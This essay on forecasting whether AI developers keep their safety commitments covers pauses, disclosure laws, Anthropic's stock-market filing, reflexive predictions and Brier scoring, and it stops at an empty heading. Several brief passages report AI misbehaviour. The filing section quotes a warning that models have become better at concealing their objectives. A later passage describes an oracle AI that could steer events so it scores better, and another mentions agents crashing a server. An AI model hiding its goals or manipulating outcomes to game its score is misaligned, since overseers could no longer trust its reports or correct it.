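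A forecaster needs separate probabilities for what Anthropic will do and what it will promise. The August pause is good evidence about Anthropic's conduct but very weak evidence about its future promises. The chance of another short pause depends on how often serious incidents occur and whether leaders think a few weeks' work would fix the cause. The chance that Anthropic restores a binding promise to pause depends more on what it would gain by giving up its freedom to decide.

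A voluntary pause in training should not change forecasts about other commitments much either. Suppose the imaginary developer had paused some training after a similar incident. The chance of a pause might be 40% if the developer treats commitments as binding, 50% if its leaders decide case by case, and 20% if it mainly wants publicity. The weights on these assumptions would change from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.10, and the chance that it publishes the audit would rise only from 49% to 52%. The pause makes the publicity assumption less plausible, but the weight shifts to case-by-case judgement, under which the audit is still more likely than not to be late or missing.

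The pauses are also weaker evidence because they were short. Both companies stopped particular kinds of work for weeks, which almost any developer could survive. Critics of the old RSP doubted that Anthropic would stop for months or years while its rivals continued, and a short pause is nearly as probable if those critics were right as if they were wrong.

As far as is known, Mowshowitz has not said whether the August pause or the November training delay meets his condition for admitting he was wrong about Anthropic. The August pause probably doesn't, because it covered only some training environments. The November delay is more likely to, but he had little time to respond to it, so his silence shouldn't be taken as a judgment either way.

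### Announcements and one-sided news

Forecasters often mistake a developer's announcement for proof that it kept its commitment. Anyone who in September recorded Altman's pledge as kept would have been surprised in November, and anyone who records OpenAI's plan to deepen its agreements as carried out may be surprised again. Anthropic's October 15 announcement was better evidence because METR could confirm or contradict it, and METR's reports three weeks later were better still.

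Yudkowsky goes further and asks people to count only outcomes, ignoring promises that no company has yet had to honor. This keeps forecasters from being fooled by announcements, but it also discards useful information. For example, METR has already published an awkward conclusion about Anthropic from inside the company, which a forecaster waiting for the final outcome would ignore.

People also tend to update only on news that supports what they already think. Bayes' rule provides a check against this. Before the news about the imaginary developer's other commitment arrived, there was a 51% chance of a breach, which would lower the forecast to 32%, and a 49% chance that the developer would keep the commitment, which would raise the forecast to 66%. The weighted average is 49%, the same as the original forecast. If the next piece of news will probably lower the forecast, the less likely good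 news must raise it by enough to compensate. A forecaster who expects to be less confident on average next month should lower the forecast now.

The lists that Calvin and Amodei exchanged in October, included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), show how selected news can mislead. A reader who saw only one list could change a forecast a lot. But each man chose items that helped his case, so they justify a revision only if they are better or worse than the reader would have expected from someone looking for such items.

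After the November agreements, OpenAI published data on the perplexity of its models over time, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz, who had just criticized the company at length, called this an excellent sign. Releasing data is easier than letting outsiders read internal messages, so a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 seems right. That raises the forecast of employee-like access from 21% to 23%. A forecaster who lowered it because of the dismissed researchers' testimony has no good reason to leave out the data release.

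## How disclosure by companies changes the forecast

OpenAI chose to publish its perplexity data, and it could have withheld the data if the numbers had looked bad. Forecasters get most of their information about a safety commitment from the company that made it, so the company can select which evidence they see.

Disclosure also changes what companies do. A company that has published a promise faces greater consequences for breaking it, because outsiders can compare its words with its conduct. A company that expects this comparison may promise less, so publication can make promises both more reliable and less ambitious.

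### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a seller will reveal what it knows. Their theory applies to claims that buyers can verify, not to cheap talk.

Suppose every AI developer has had an audit that scores its security from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but can't publish a false one. Customers who see no score assume the developer is as secure as the average silent one.

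If no developer published its score, customers would assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. Customers would then know that the silent developers had scored below 50 and would assume 25, so those between 25 and 50 would publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until only a developer with a score of zero had no reason to publish.

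Fewer developers disclose if publishing is costly. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because it has to pay lawyers to review the text. If developers scoring below t stay silent, customers assume that they score t/2, the average for that group. A developer scoring exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2, and t is 20. Only the worst fifth stay silent, and customers are right to be suspicious of them.

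The theory fails more seriously when customers can't tell whether a developer has anything to reveal, a problem that Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. Suppose publishing is free again, but only half of the developers have had an audit and customers don't know which half. Let x be the score that customers assume when they see nothing. Audited developers below x stay silent, and they mix with the unaudited half, whose average is 50. The assumed score has to equal the average of everyone who is silent:

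x = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (x/100)]

The solution is x ≈ 41. A developer that scored 10 can stay silent and be trusted as much as one that scored 41, because 71% of silent developers have no score. If customers knew that 90% of developers had been audited, x would fall to 24.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has broken an if-then commitment, because they don't know whether it has met the trigger. In the security audit example, suppose there was a 30% chance that the developer found dangerous cyber capabilities early in the year, and the usual 45% chance that it would then publish on time. If it has published nothing by the end of the year, the chance that it made the finding and broke its promise is (0.30 × 0.55) / (0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70), or 19%. If a law had forced the developer to disclose the finding, its failure to publish on time would prove a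 breach.

Unraveling also requires an audience that penalizes companies for not disclosing. The companies that stopped mentioning their emissions targets risked little, since investors hardly reacted even to those that admitted missing theirs.

### What the laws require

A disclosure law limits a company's freedom to stay silent. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework if they have trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design. The European Union's AI Act sets its own duties, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them.

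| Law | What developers must publish | Must they follow their own framework? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A framework, the reasons for any material change to it, and a report with each new frontier model | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar framework and reports | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
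| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | A summary of training data, plus summaries of the framework and model reports in some cases if they signed the Code | Indirectly, if they signed the Code | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has addressed frontier developers in SB 315, and a forecaster should read its wording before assuming that it matches California's.

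Much of the required information goes only to officials. Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. European developers send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A forecaster who can see these levels knows at least one trigger in advance.

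California's fine is tiny next to the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes, according to Bloomberg figures that Mowshowitz cites in thezvi. The European limit is higher and rises with revenue. At 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, it would be $138 million. In California, a developer would probably worry more about an investigation, the publicity around it and the documents it brought out than about the fine.

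SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those outside the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can drop a voluntary promise to publish a risk assessment, but it may break the law if it publishes one it knows is false.

Each developer writes its own framework, so it largely decides what the law will hold it to. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, points out that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger California bill. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, which asked for amendments to SB 1047 and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei says in the reply reprinted by thezvi that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

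### An early allegation

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior in such a model and that OpenAI had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

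Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, cites the episode as one reason to doubt that OpenAI follows its framework consistently. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the episode.

The dispute was about the wording of a trigger that OpenAI had written itself. Under SB 53, losing such a dispute could now lead to a fine as well as embarrassment, so developers have more reason to interpret their old promises narrowly and word new ones carefully.

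### Separate frameworks for compliance

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the RSP as a separate, voluntary policy. One reason it gives is that the law and the RSP define "catastrophic" differently. California counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents.

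The separation also affects which promises California can enforce. Calvin complained that the compliance framework is weaker than the RSP and has nothing binding about internal models. The RSP does contain promises about them, including one to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway research than any model Anthropic has already publicly analyzed. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could miss that deadline without breaking its legally enforceable framework.

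Calvin's complaint can be correct even if Anthropic's compliance framework fully satisfies SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, but the description doesn't have to promise any particular action by any particular date.

The best argument for the flexibility Amodei wants is that a company might stop making ambitious promises if the state could fine it for missing any of them. A company with two documents can keep its ambitious promises in one and put the promises the state can enforce in the other. But this also lets Anthropic choose which of its promises the state can enforce, and it has an obvious reason to leave out the most demanding ones.

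OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the EU's Code. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework and found several differences:

- In the older document, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical capability, and the newer one has no equivalent.
- OpenAI commits in the older document to working with outsiders on tests, but writes in the newer one only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
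- The older document gives a named group of OpenAI staff responsibility for judging capabilities and safeguards.
- The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one mostly covers models that it releases.

Leaving an optional promise out of a legal document is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't intend to keep it, because careful lawyers would leave it out even if the company fully intended to keep it. The campaign therefore goes too far in seeing serious doubt about OpenAI's commitment to everything it left out. Suppose lawyers would omit such a promise 80% of the time if the company intended to keep it and 95% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, which lowers a 60% forecast to 56%.

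The older document's history is better evidence. OpenAI had written that it would review the document at least once a year and update it before any model reached a critical capability. By September 2026, it had not changed the text for 17 months, although it had classified Astra as critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI may have reviewed the text without changing it, so it didn't clearly break the annual promise, but it did not make the promised update before Astra reached the critical level. The company acknowledged the gap on August 18, when it said it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework.

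### Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are its most useful documents for checking past promises, because the company has to report its own lapses in them. In each report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous one and any safety goals it missed. It must also review decisions made between reports to use risky models internally. A forecaster can therefore compare consecutive reports and look for safeguards that disappeared without explanation.

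Anthropic writes the reports, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve them, so the selection problem remains. The company limits it by giving the full version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Hundreds of people might therefore notice a false claim. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to protect them from retaliation. In the public version, Anthropic has to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each.

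In a full outside review, reviewers who don't work for Anthropic see its report almost unredacted, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments address the quality of the report's reasoning and whether any redaction hides something relevant to the reviewers' disagreements. A forecaster learns from the comments whether the redacted passages matter, which is usually impossible to judge from the redacted report alone.

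Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, which the policy defines as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes. Friendship doesn't count, so the social ties METR discloses would not disqualify it.

The next Risk Report may test Anthropic's promise to obtain such a review, which depends on the AI research threshold and on how much Anthropic redacts from the public version. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met only on the basis of expected progress. If so, Anthropic could still argue that no existing model has crossed it. Anthropic would have more trouble avoiding the redaction condition, because the Trust can decide on its own that a report meets it.

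### Anthropic's stock-market filing

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1*, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risks out of more than 250.

Anthropic warns investors that AI could progress beyond the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's admission that its ability to measure how well its models share its goals "may decline", partly because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic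 εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the company promises to keep testing models before release but can't guarantee that its measures will work or that competitors will take similar ones.

These passages are weak evidence that Anthropic expects to fail, because lawyers write risk factors to limit liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out something important, but they have little basis for suing over a warning about something that never happened. A company therefore has good reason to mention every serious danger, whatever it plans to do about it. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly include sprawling lists of this kind (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

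John Coffee, a securities-law scholar, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that Anthropic's liability for fraud is lower if disaster strikes after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has signed off on its disclosures. The protection comes from having warned investors, because the SEC doesn't endorse what a company writes. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the shares.

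Suppose a company that will keep its safety promises has a 97% chance of warning that its safeguards might fail, and a company that won't has a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, so a warning lowers a 45% forecast that the company will keep its promises by about half a percentage point. The same reasoning applies to the reassuring parts of a disclosure. Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), but it also tells investors that it can't assure them it will achieve that purpose.

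Facts in the filing are much better evidence than warnings, because a company that misstates them can face expensive lawsuits. One useful fact is the size of Anthropic's cloud contracts. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi, puts them at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which the company can't cancel. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If Anthropic shut down everything for six weeks, it would pay roughly $5 billion to $7 billion for computers it wasn't using. A pause in training alone would waste less, because the company could use the same chips to serve customers.

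Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It could afford to pause for several weeks, but its contracts would make pausing for several years very expensive. This fits its record, since it has accepted short delays but dropped its general promise to pause.

The filing also shows who could change Anthropic's safety policies. The Trust generally elects a majority of the board, which approves changes to the RSP. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that they and the employees could together overrule the Trust. Public shareholders can't vote to change the policies, but they can put pressure on the company by selling their shares or suing it.

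Anthropic has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This duty legally allows the board to accept a delay for safety, but doesn't specify when the board should.

Mowshowitz read the relevant parts of the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but will not slow AI development unilaterally. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

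Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally adds little to a forecast, because the company had already limited its promises to delay in the February version of the RSP. The refusal also doesn't rule out every delay. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced its six-week postponement of training without waiting for its competitors.

### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI has made some safety promises that it can't rewrite alone. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it restructure as a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions. The most important is that its directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. On paper this is a stronger rule than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. A safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit can also require the company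 to reduce risks or halt the release of a model.

Not For Private Gain checked each concession in September 2026. It rated five as kept and eight as presumably kept, meaning it had seen no sign of a violation. It rated three as possibly violated and one as partly kept, and could not determine the status of another. The last two were not due yet. Of the 18 that had come due, OpenAI had clearly kept 28%, or 72% if the presumed cases count. The gap between these figures shows how little outsiders can see, even when a promise is legally binding.

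One possible violation is of the rule about considering only the mission. The campaign points to the attack on Hugging Face. Before that attack, OpenAI's agents had crashed a server, and OpenAI patched it and then resumed cyber tests within three days. This may have been a bad decision, but it doesn't show that directors put profits first, or even that they knew about it. The reviewers also have a side in the dispute. They include Calvin, and they called the restructuring a major loss for the public.

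Some of the best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers comes from testimony in Elon Musk's case against Altman. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested delays to two models, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Testimony under oath is better evidence than a press release, because a witness can face prosecution for lying and the other side's lawyers can cross-examine them. But Kolter's testimony did not make clear when the delays happened or what caused them.

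One concession may give forecasters more evidence. OpenAI has to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, with the first due about a year after the restructuring. The campaign wants the report to include how often the committee has delayed a model, how it learned of incidents and how many staff it has. If OpenAI publishes specific numbers, forecasters could compare them from year to year. They would learn much less from a general description, because a negligent company could write one too.

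| | Risk Reports with outside review | Anthropic's stock-market filing | OpenAI's undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To explain risks and safeguards | To inform investors and limit liability | To obtain permission to restructure |
| Who can check it | Reviewers and employees | The SEC, investors and courts | Two attorneys general |
| Can the company drop the duty alone? | Yes, by revising the RSP | No | No |
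| Best use in a forecast | Whether safeguards changed | Finances and who holds power | Whether directors can legally put safety first |
| Main weakness | The company writes the report | Warnings cover every possibility | Outsiders see little of what happens |

The reviewed Risk Report deserves the most weight of the three in a forecast about safeguards. The attorneys general have more power than any reviewer, but until they publish their findings, outsiders are in the same position as customers who can't tell whether a silent company has anything to hide.

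### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Even if the imaginary developer moves its promise about the security audit into a framework that a law like California's requires it to follow, the developer can still change the text.

The leaders who decide case by case face the same harms as before: 10 to 40 units from publishing the audit, less 2 for goodwill, and 12 from rewriting the promise. Suppose that under the law, withholding the audit does 30 units of harm instead of 20. The law also gives the company's lawyers a reason to check its promises before every important test, so the chance that the company will foresee the finding in time to rewrite the promise rises from 50% to 70%.

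Leaders who are caught by surprise now publish if the harm is below 32 units, which has a 22/30 (73%) chance of happening. Leaders who see the finding coming still have a 13% chance of publishing.

| What the developer does after making the finding | Voluntary promise | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes on time | 27% | 31% |
| Had already rewritten the promise | 43% | 61% |
| Breaches | 30% | 8% |

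The chance of a breach falls by almost three-quarters, but most of that probability shifts to the developer rewriting its commitment. With the earlier weights on the developer's motives and the other assumptions unchanged, the overall chance of publication on time rises only from 42% to 45%. It would rise more if the law also made rewriting more embarrassing by forcing the developer to explain itself in public.

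The developer also chooses the wording of the legal version. It might write that it "may" publish the audit, as OpenAI did with outside input, and then it couldn't breach the promise. Suppose there is a 40% chance of this, and that leaders who decide case by case would then see no reason to publish. If the weak version replaces the voluntary promise, the chance that such leaders publish is 0.6 × 31%, or 19%, down from 27% before the law. If the voluntary promise stays in force beside the legal one, the chance is 0.6 × 31% + 0.4 × 27%, or 29%.

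This gives some support to Amodei's defense of keeping two documents, but only while the company takes the voluntary one seriously. A forecaster should track both, because a developer could comply fully with its legal framework while quietly removing the promise to publish from the voluntary document.

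## Publishing a forecast and scoring it

Publishing a forecast of whether a developer will keep a promise can change the probability that the promise is kept, because the developer, its staff or its rivals may behave differently after reading it. A forecast that has this effect is called reflexive. Publication also lets other people score the forecast later, provided they can establish what the forecast was and when it was made.

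### How readers can change the outcome

If someone publishes a high probability that the imaginary developer will break its promise about the security audit, the forecast may shame the company into keeping it. Employees who had assumed the audit was on schedule might ask about it, and a director who had never heard of the deadline might raise it at a board meeting.

The same forecast could also reduce the backlash to a breach, because people are less angry when a company breaks a promise they never expected it to keep. After Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, one LessWrong commenter told Karnofsky that he wasn't really angry about the change because it was already "priced in".

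The developer deciding whether to delay a model shows how much this could matter. It would lose 30 units by waiting, it values waiting at 15 for safety if no rival proceeds, and it would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its promise. Suppose that the loss of reputation shrinks to 20(1 − p) when everyone has read and believed a probability p that it will break the promise. The developer then waits only if

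15 + 20(1 − p) ≥ 30, so p ≤ 0.25

Suppose a developer will keep its promise if people believe a forecast that it has a 10% chance of breaking it, but will break the promise if they believe a forecast of 60%. A forecast of either 0% or 100% would then turn out to be right, as long as people believed it.

### A correct forecast that people react to

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, because people would react to them and make them wrong. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached a similar result about election polls that year.

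Suppose that the audit forecast works mainly by shaming the developer, and that the chance of a breach is 0.6 − 0.5p when the forecaster publishes p. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the chance falls to 30% and the forecast is wrong. Publishing 30% instead raises the chance to 45%, which is wrong too. The self-consistent forecast is the value of p that equals the chance it produces:

p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so 1.5p = 0.6 and p = 0.4

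If the forecaster publishes 40%, people react, and the chance of a breach becomes 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 40%. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

A fixed point must exist if the outcome stays within limits and the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A probability meets the first condition because it always stays between 0 and 1. When the forecast is 0, the resulting chance can't be lower than the forecast, and when the forecast is 1, the chance can't be higher. If the chance changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point.

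The philosopher Roger Buck described a forecaster who corrects a forecast, sees people react, corrects it again, and so on forever. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood their theorem. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. For example, if publishing a forecast of p made the chance of a breach 1 − p, a forecaster who published 60% would correct it to 40%, then back to 60%, and never settle, although a forecast of 50% would have been right from the start.

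If the chance of a breach jumps when the published forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose the developer's board hires an outside auditor only if the published chance of a breach is at least 50%. The chance is 20% with the auditor and 60% without. Any forecast below 50% leads to a chance of 60%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to 20%, so every forecast is wrong. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

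Even when a fixed point exists, forecasters rarely have the information needed to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know how people will react to the forecast, including how much they will believe it. If readers of the audit forecast react only half as strongly, the chance of a breach is 0.6 − 0.25p and the fixed point moves from 40% to 48%. If nobody reads the forecast, the correct forecast is 60%.

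Palacio-Vera also distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Customers in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. A developer that drops its pledge to pause because it expects its rivals to drop theirs is a tracker. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can turn out correct even if no correct private one was possible. A forecast that every developer will abandon its pledge could therefore come true partly because many people believed it.

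### Performative prediction

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues generalized this problem under the name performative prediction, in which forecasts influence the data that the forecaster observes. For example, a prediction that a patient will develop heart disease can lead to treatment that prevents it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasts can match outcomes on average even when a small change in the forecast makes the risk jump, provided that forecasters can choose their forecasts partly at random and have enough past cases to learn from. For example, a forecaster with many developers like the one whose board hires an auditor could publish 49% for about 73% of them and 50% for the rest. On average, 49% of the developers would then break their promises, which matches the average forecast.

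But the forecast for each developer would still be wrong, since that developer's true chance would be either 60% or 20%. Someone forecasting whether OpenAI will keep one pledge can't average over hundreds of similar companies, so Perdomo's result is of little practical use to them.

### Do developers react to forecasts?

These reaction formulas are invented, and nobody knows whether AI developers react to forecasts at all. When Anthropic explained why it had removed its commitment to pause, it did not cite a forecast as a reason. This is only weak evidence that forecasts have no effect, because a company would rarely admit that an outsider's prediction had influenced it.

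Developers react to some kinds of public criticism. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Anthropic had similar agreements, some of which also barred people from revealing they had signed. According to Samin, Anthropic did not address this until July, after Habryka had publicly described its agreements. But Habryka had exposed something Anthropic was already doing, and a company can more easily dismiss a prediction about what it will do next year.

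Mowshowitz, however, thinks Karnofsky used people's belief that RSPs contained hard commitments as another reason to remove those commitments. If so, confidence that a company will keep its promises can also encourage the company to withdraw them.

Most published forecasts probably have little effect on what the developer does. A play-money market with 29 traders, for example, was unlikely to influence Anthropic's board. A forecast from a regulator, a large investor or the company's own employees would be more likely to affect the company's behavior, and its author should consider how.

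### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if the answer is no | Score if the answer is yes |
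|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 21% | 0.044 | 0.624 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Habryka's market on Manifold once stood at 21%, which would score 0.044 if the judges answer no. Hubinger's forecast that there was a "reasonable chance" of a pause can't be scored, because he could have meant 21%, which would score nearly as well as 5% if the answer is no, or 60%, which would score much worse than 50%.

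Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 21% therefore expects to score best by answering 21%.

The calculation is slightly different for a question with more than two possible answers, because it adds up the squared gaps for all of them. For example, a forecaster might give a developer a 60% chance of never facing the trigger, a 25% chance of weakening its promise first, a 6% chance of holding back a model and a 9% chance of releasing it anyway. If the developer weakens its promise, the score is 0.6² + 0.75² + 0.06² + 0.09², or about 0.93. The worst possible score on this scale is 2.

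### When the forecaster can affect the score

The case for honesty depends on the forecaster having no influence on the outcome. Suppose the chance of a breach is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the published forecast. The honest forecast of 40% then has an expected score of 0.240. Publishing 42.5% lowers the true chance to about 39%, so the forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected score improves to 0.239. In Perdomo's terms, 40% is stable, because no other forecast would score better if the chance of a breach stayed at 40%, while 42.5% is optimal, because it has the best expected score when its effect on the outcome is included.

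That temptation is tiny, but others could be much larger. Suppose rivals copy whatever they expect each other to do, so that either a 30% or a 95% forecast would prove correct if published. The expected score would be 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. A forecaster who cared only about the score would publish 95% and so help cause the breaches.

In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider the same problem for an "oracle", an AI system that answers questions and tries to maximize its forecasting score. If the oracle's predictions can influence the world, it may have reason to give answers that make events easier to predict.

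A reflexive forecast can also get a bad score because it was useful. If a forecaster warns that a developer has a 60% chance of withholding its audit, and the warning frightens the developer into publishing it, the forecaster scores 0.36, even though 60% may have been an excellent estimate of the risk without the warning. It helps to record two probabilities, one assuming nobody reads the forecast and one assuming it is published. Only the second can be scored, but comparing it with the first lets readers judge whether the forecaster expected publication to change the outcome.

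### Why one question settles little

A single result says little about who is the better forecaster. Suppose that the true chance of some kind of breach is 5%, and that one person always forecasts 5% while another always forecasts 21%. When there is no breach, the 5% forecaster's score is better by 0.0416. When there is one, it is worse by 0.2784. The average lead per question is

0.95 × 0.0416 − 0.05 × 0.2784 = 0.0256

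Luck makes the lead vary a lot from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.32 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.070. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is 0.070/√n. Statisticians often want a difference to be at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. The 5% forecaster's lead reaches two standard errors when 0.0256 = 2 × 0.070/√n, which takes about 30 questions.

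Even after 30 questions, the 5% forecaster has about a 6% chance of being behind, because four breaches would erase the lead. A bad forecast is far easier to expose. By the same formula, about three questions would separate someone who says 5% from someone who says 60%.

Forecasters of safety commitments will struggle to find 30 suitable questions. If each question applies only when a trigger is met, and 20% of triggers are met, forecasters would need about 150 questions to get 30 results.

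Questions about rival companies also aren't independent. Someone who had predicted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would all weaken their pledges to pause would deserve credit for more than one correct forecast but fewer than four, because each change made it easier for the next company to do the same. Suppose the questions come in sets of five, one for each of five rivals, and any two outcomes in a set have a correlation of 0.3. The number of questions needed is then multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, and rises from 30 to about 65.

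### Who predicted that the RSP would weaken?

People have claimed credit for forecasts about the RSP that nobody had scored. After Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026, Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all. He asked readers to update so that they would stop being surprised each time he turned out to have been "right to call it empty".

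A commenter on LessWrong said he would love to change his mind, but wanted to see where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty before the event. He had searched and found only related statements, such as a passage in Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about executives who convince themselves that they must be first. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, had published arguments that testing can't prove an AI system safe, but the commenter replied that a policy can be inadequate without being empty. Unless someone produced a link, he suspected that Yudkowsky had made the prediction after the fact. He cited an earlier complaint about this habit, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022).

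Someone else answered that Yudkowsky had clearly made several such predictions in 2024, in a long conversation with Anthropic staff at LessOnline, a gathering for blog writers and readers. More than 30 people were in the room, and many of them could presumably confirm it.

The commenter was not satisfied, because the witness had a conflict of interest and was recalling a conversation from two years earlier. Nobody had supplied the exact wording, the level of confidence, or the other predictions Yudkowsky had made, some of which might have been wrong. The witness thought this was too strict, because people rarely publish precisely worded forecasts online, and saying something loudly in front of 30 people is about as open as most predictions get.

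They disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter accepted Yudkowsky's word that he had never trusted the RSP, but wanted much better evidence before treating him as a great forecaster. The commenter preferred a written prediction made in advance, though he would accept a report from the time or his own memory of hearing it. The witness conceded that his testimony alone was weak evidence, but thought two or three other people's recollections would add quite a lot. The commenter agreed that he would then revise his view.

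Anyone who was in the room should give Yudkowsky some credit. Strangers should give him less, because they can't tell whether he predicted this particular change or just said that AI companies couldn't be trusted. The word "empty" would be hard to score even with a date attached. Yudkowsky was right if it meant that Anthropic would drop its pause commitment before honoring it, but the ASL-3 safeguards count against him if it meant that the policy would change nothing.

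Failures should be held to the same standard of evidence as successes. In a related argument about Yudkowsky's record, one participant complained that a critic refused to credit Yudkowsky for loosely worded successes but readily counted loosely worded mistakes against him.

### Hindsight bias

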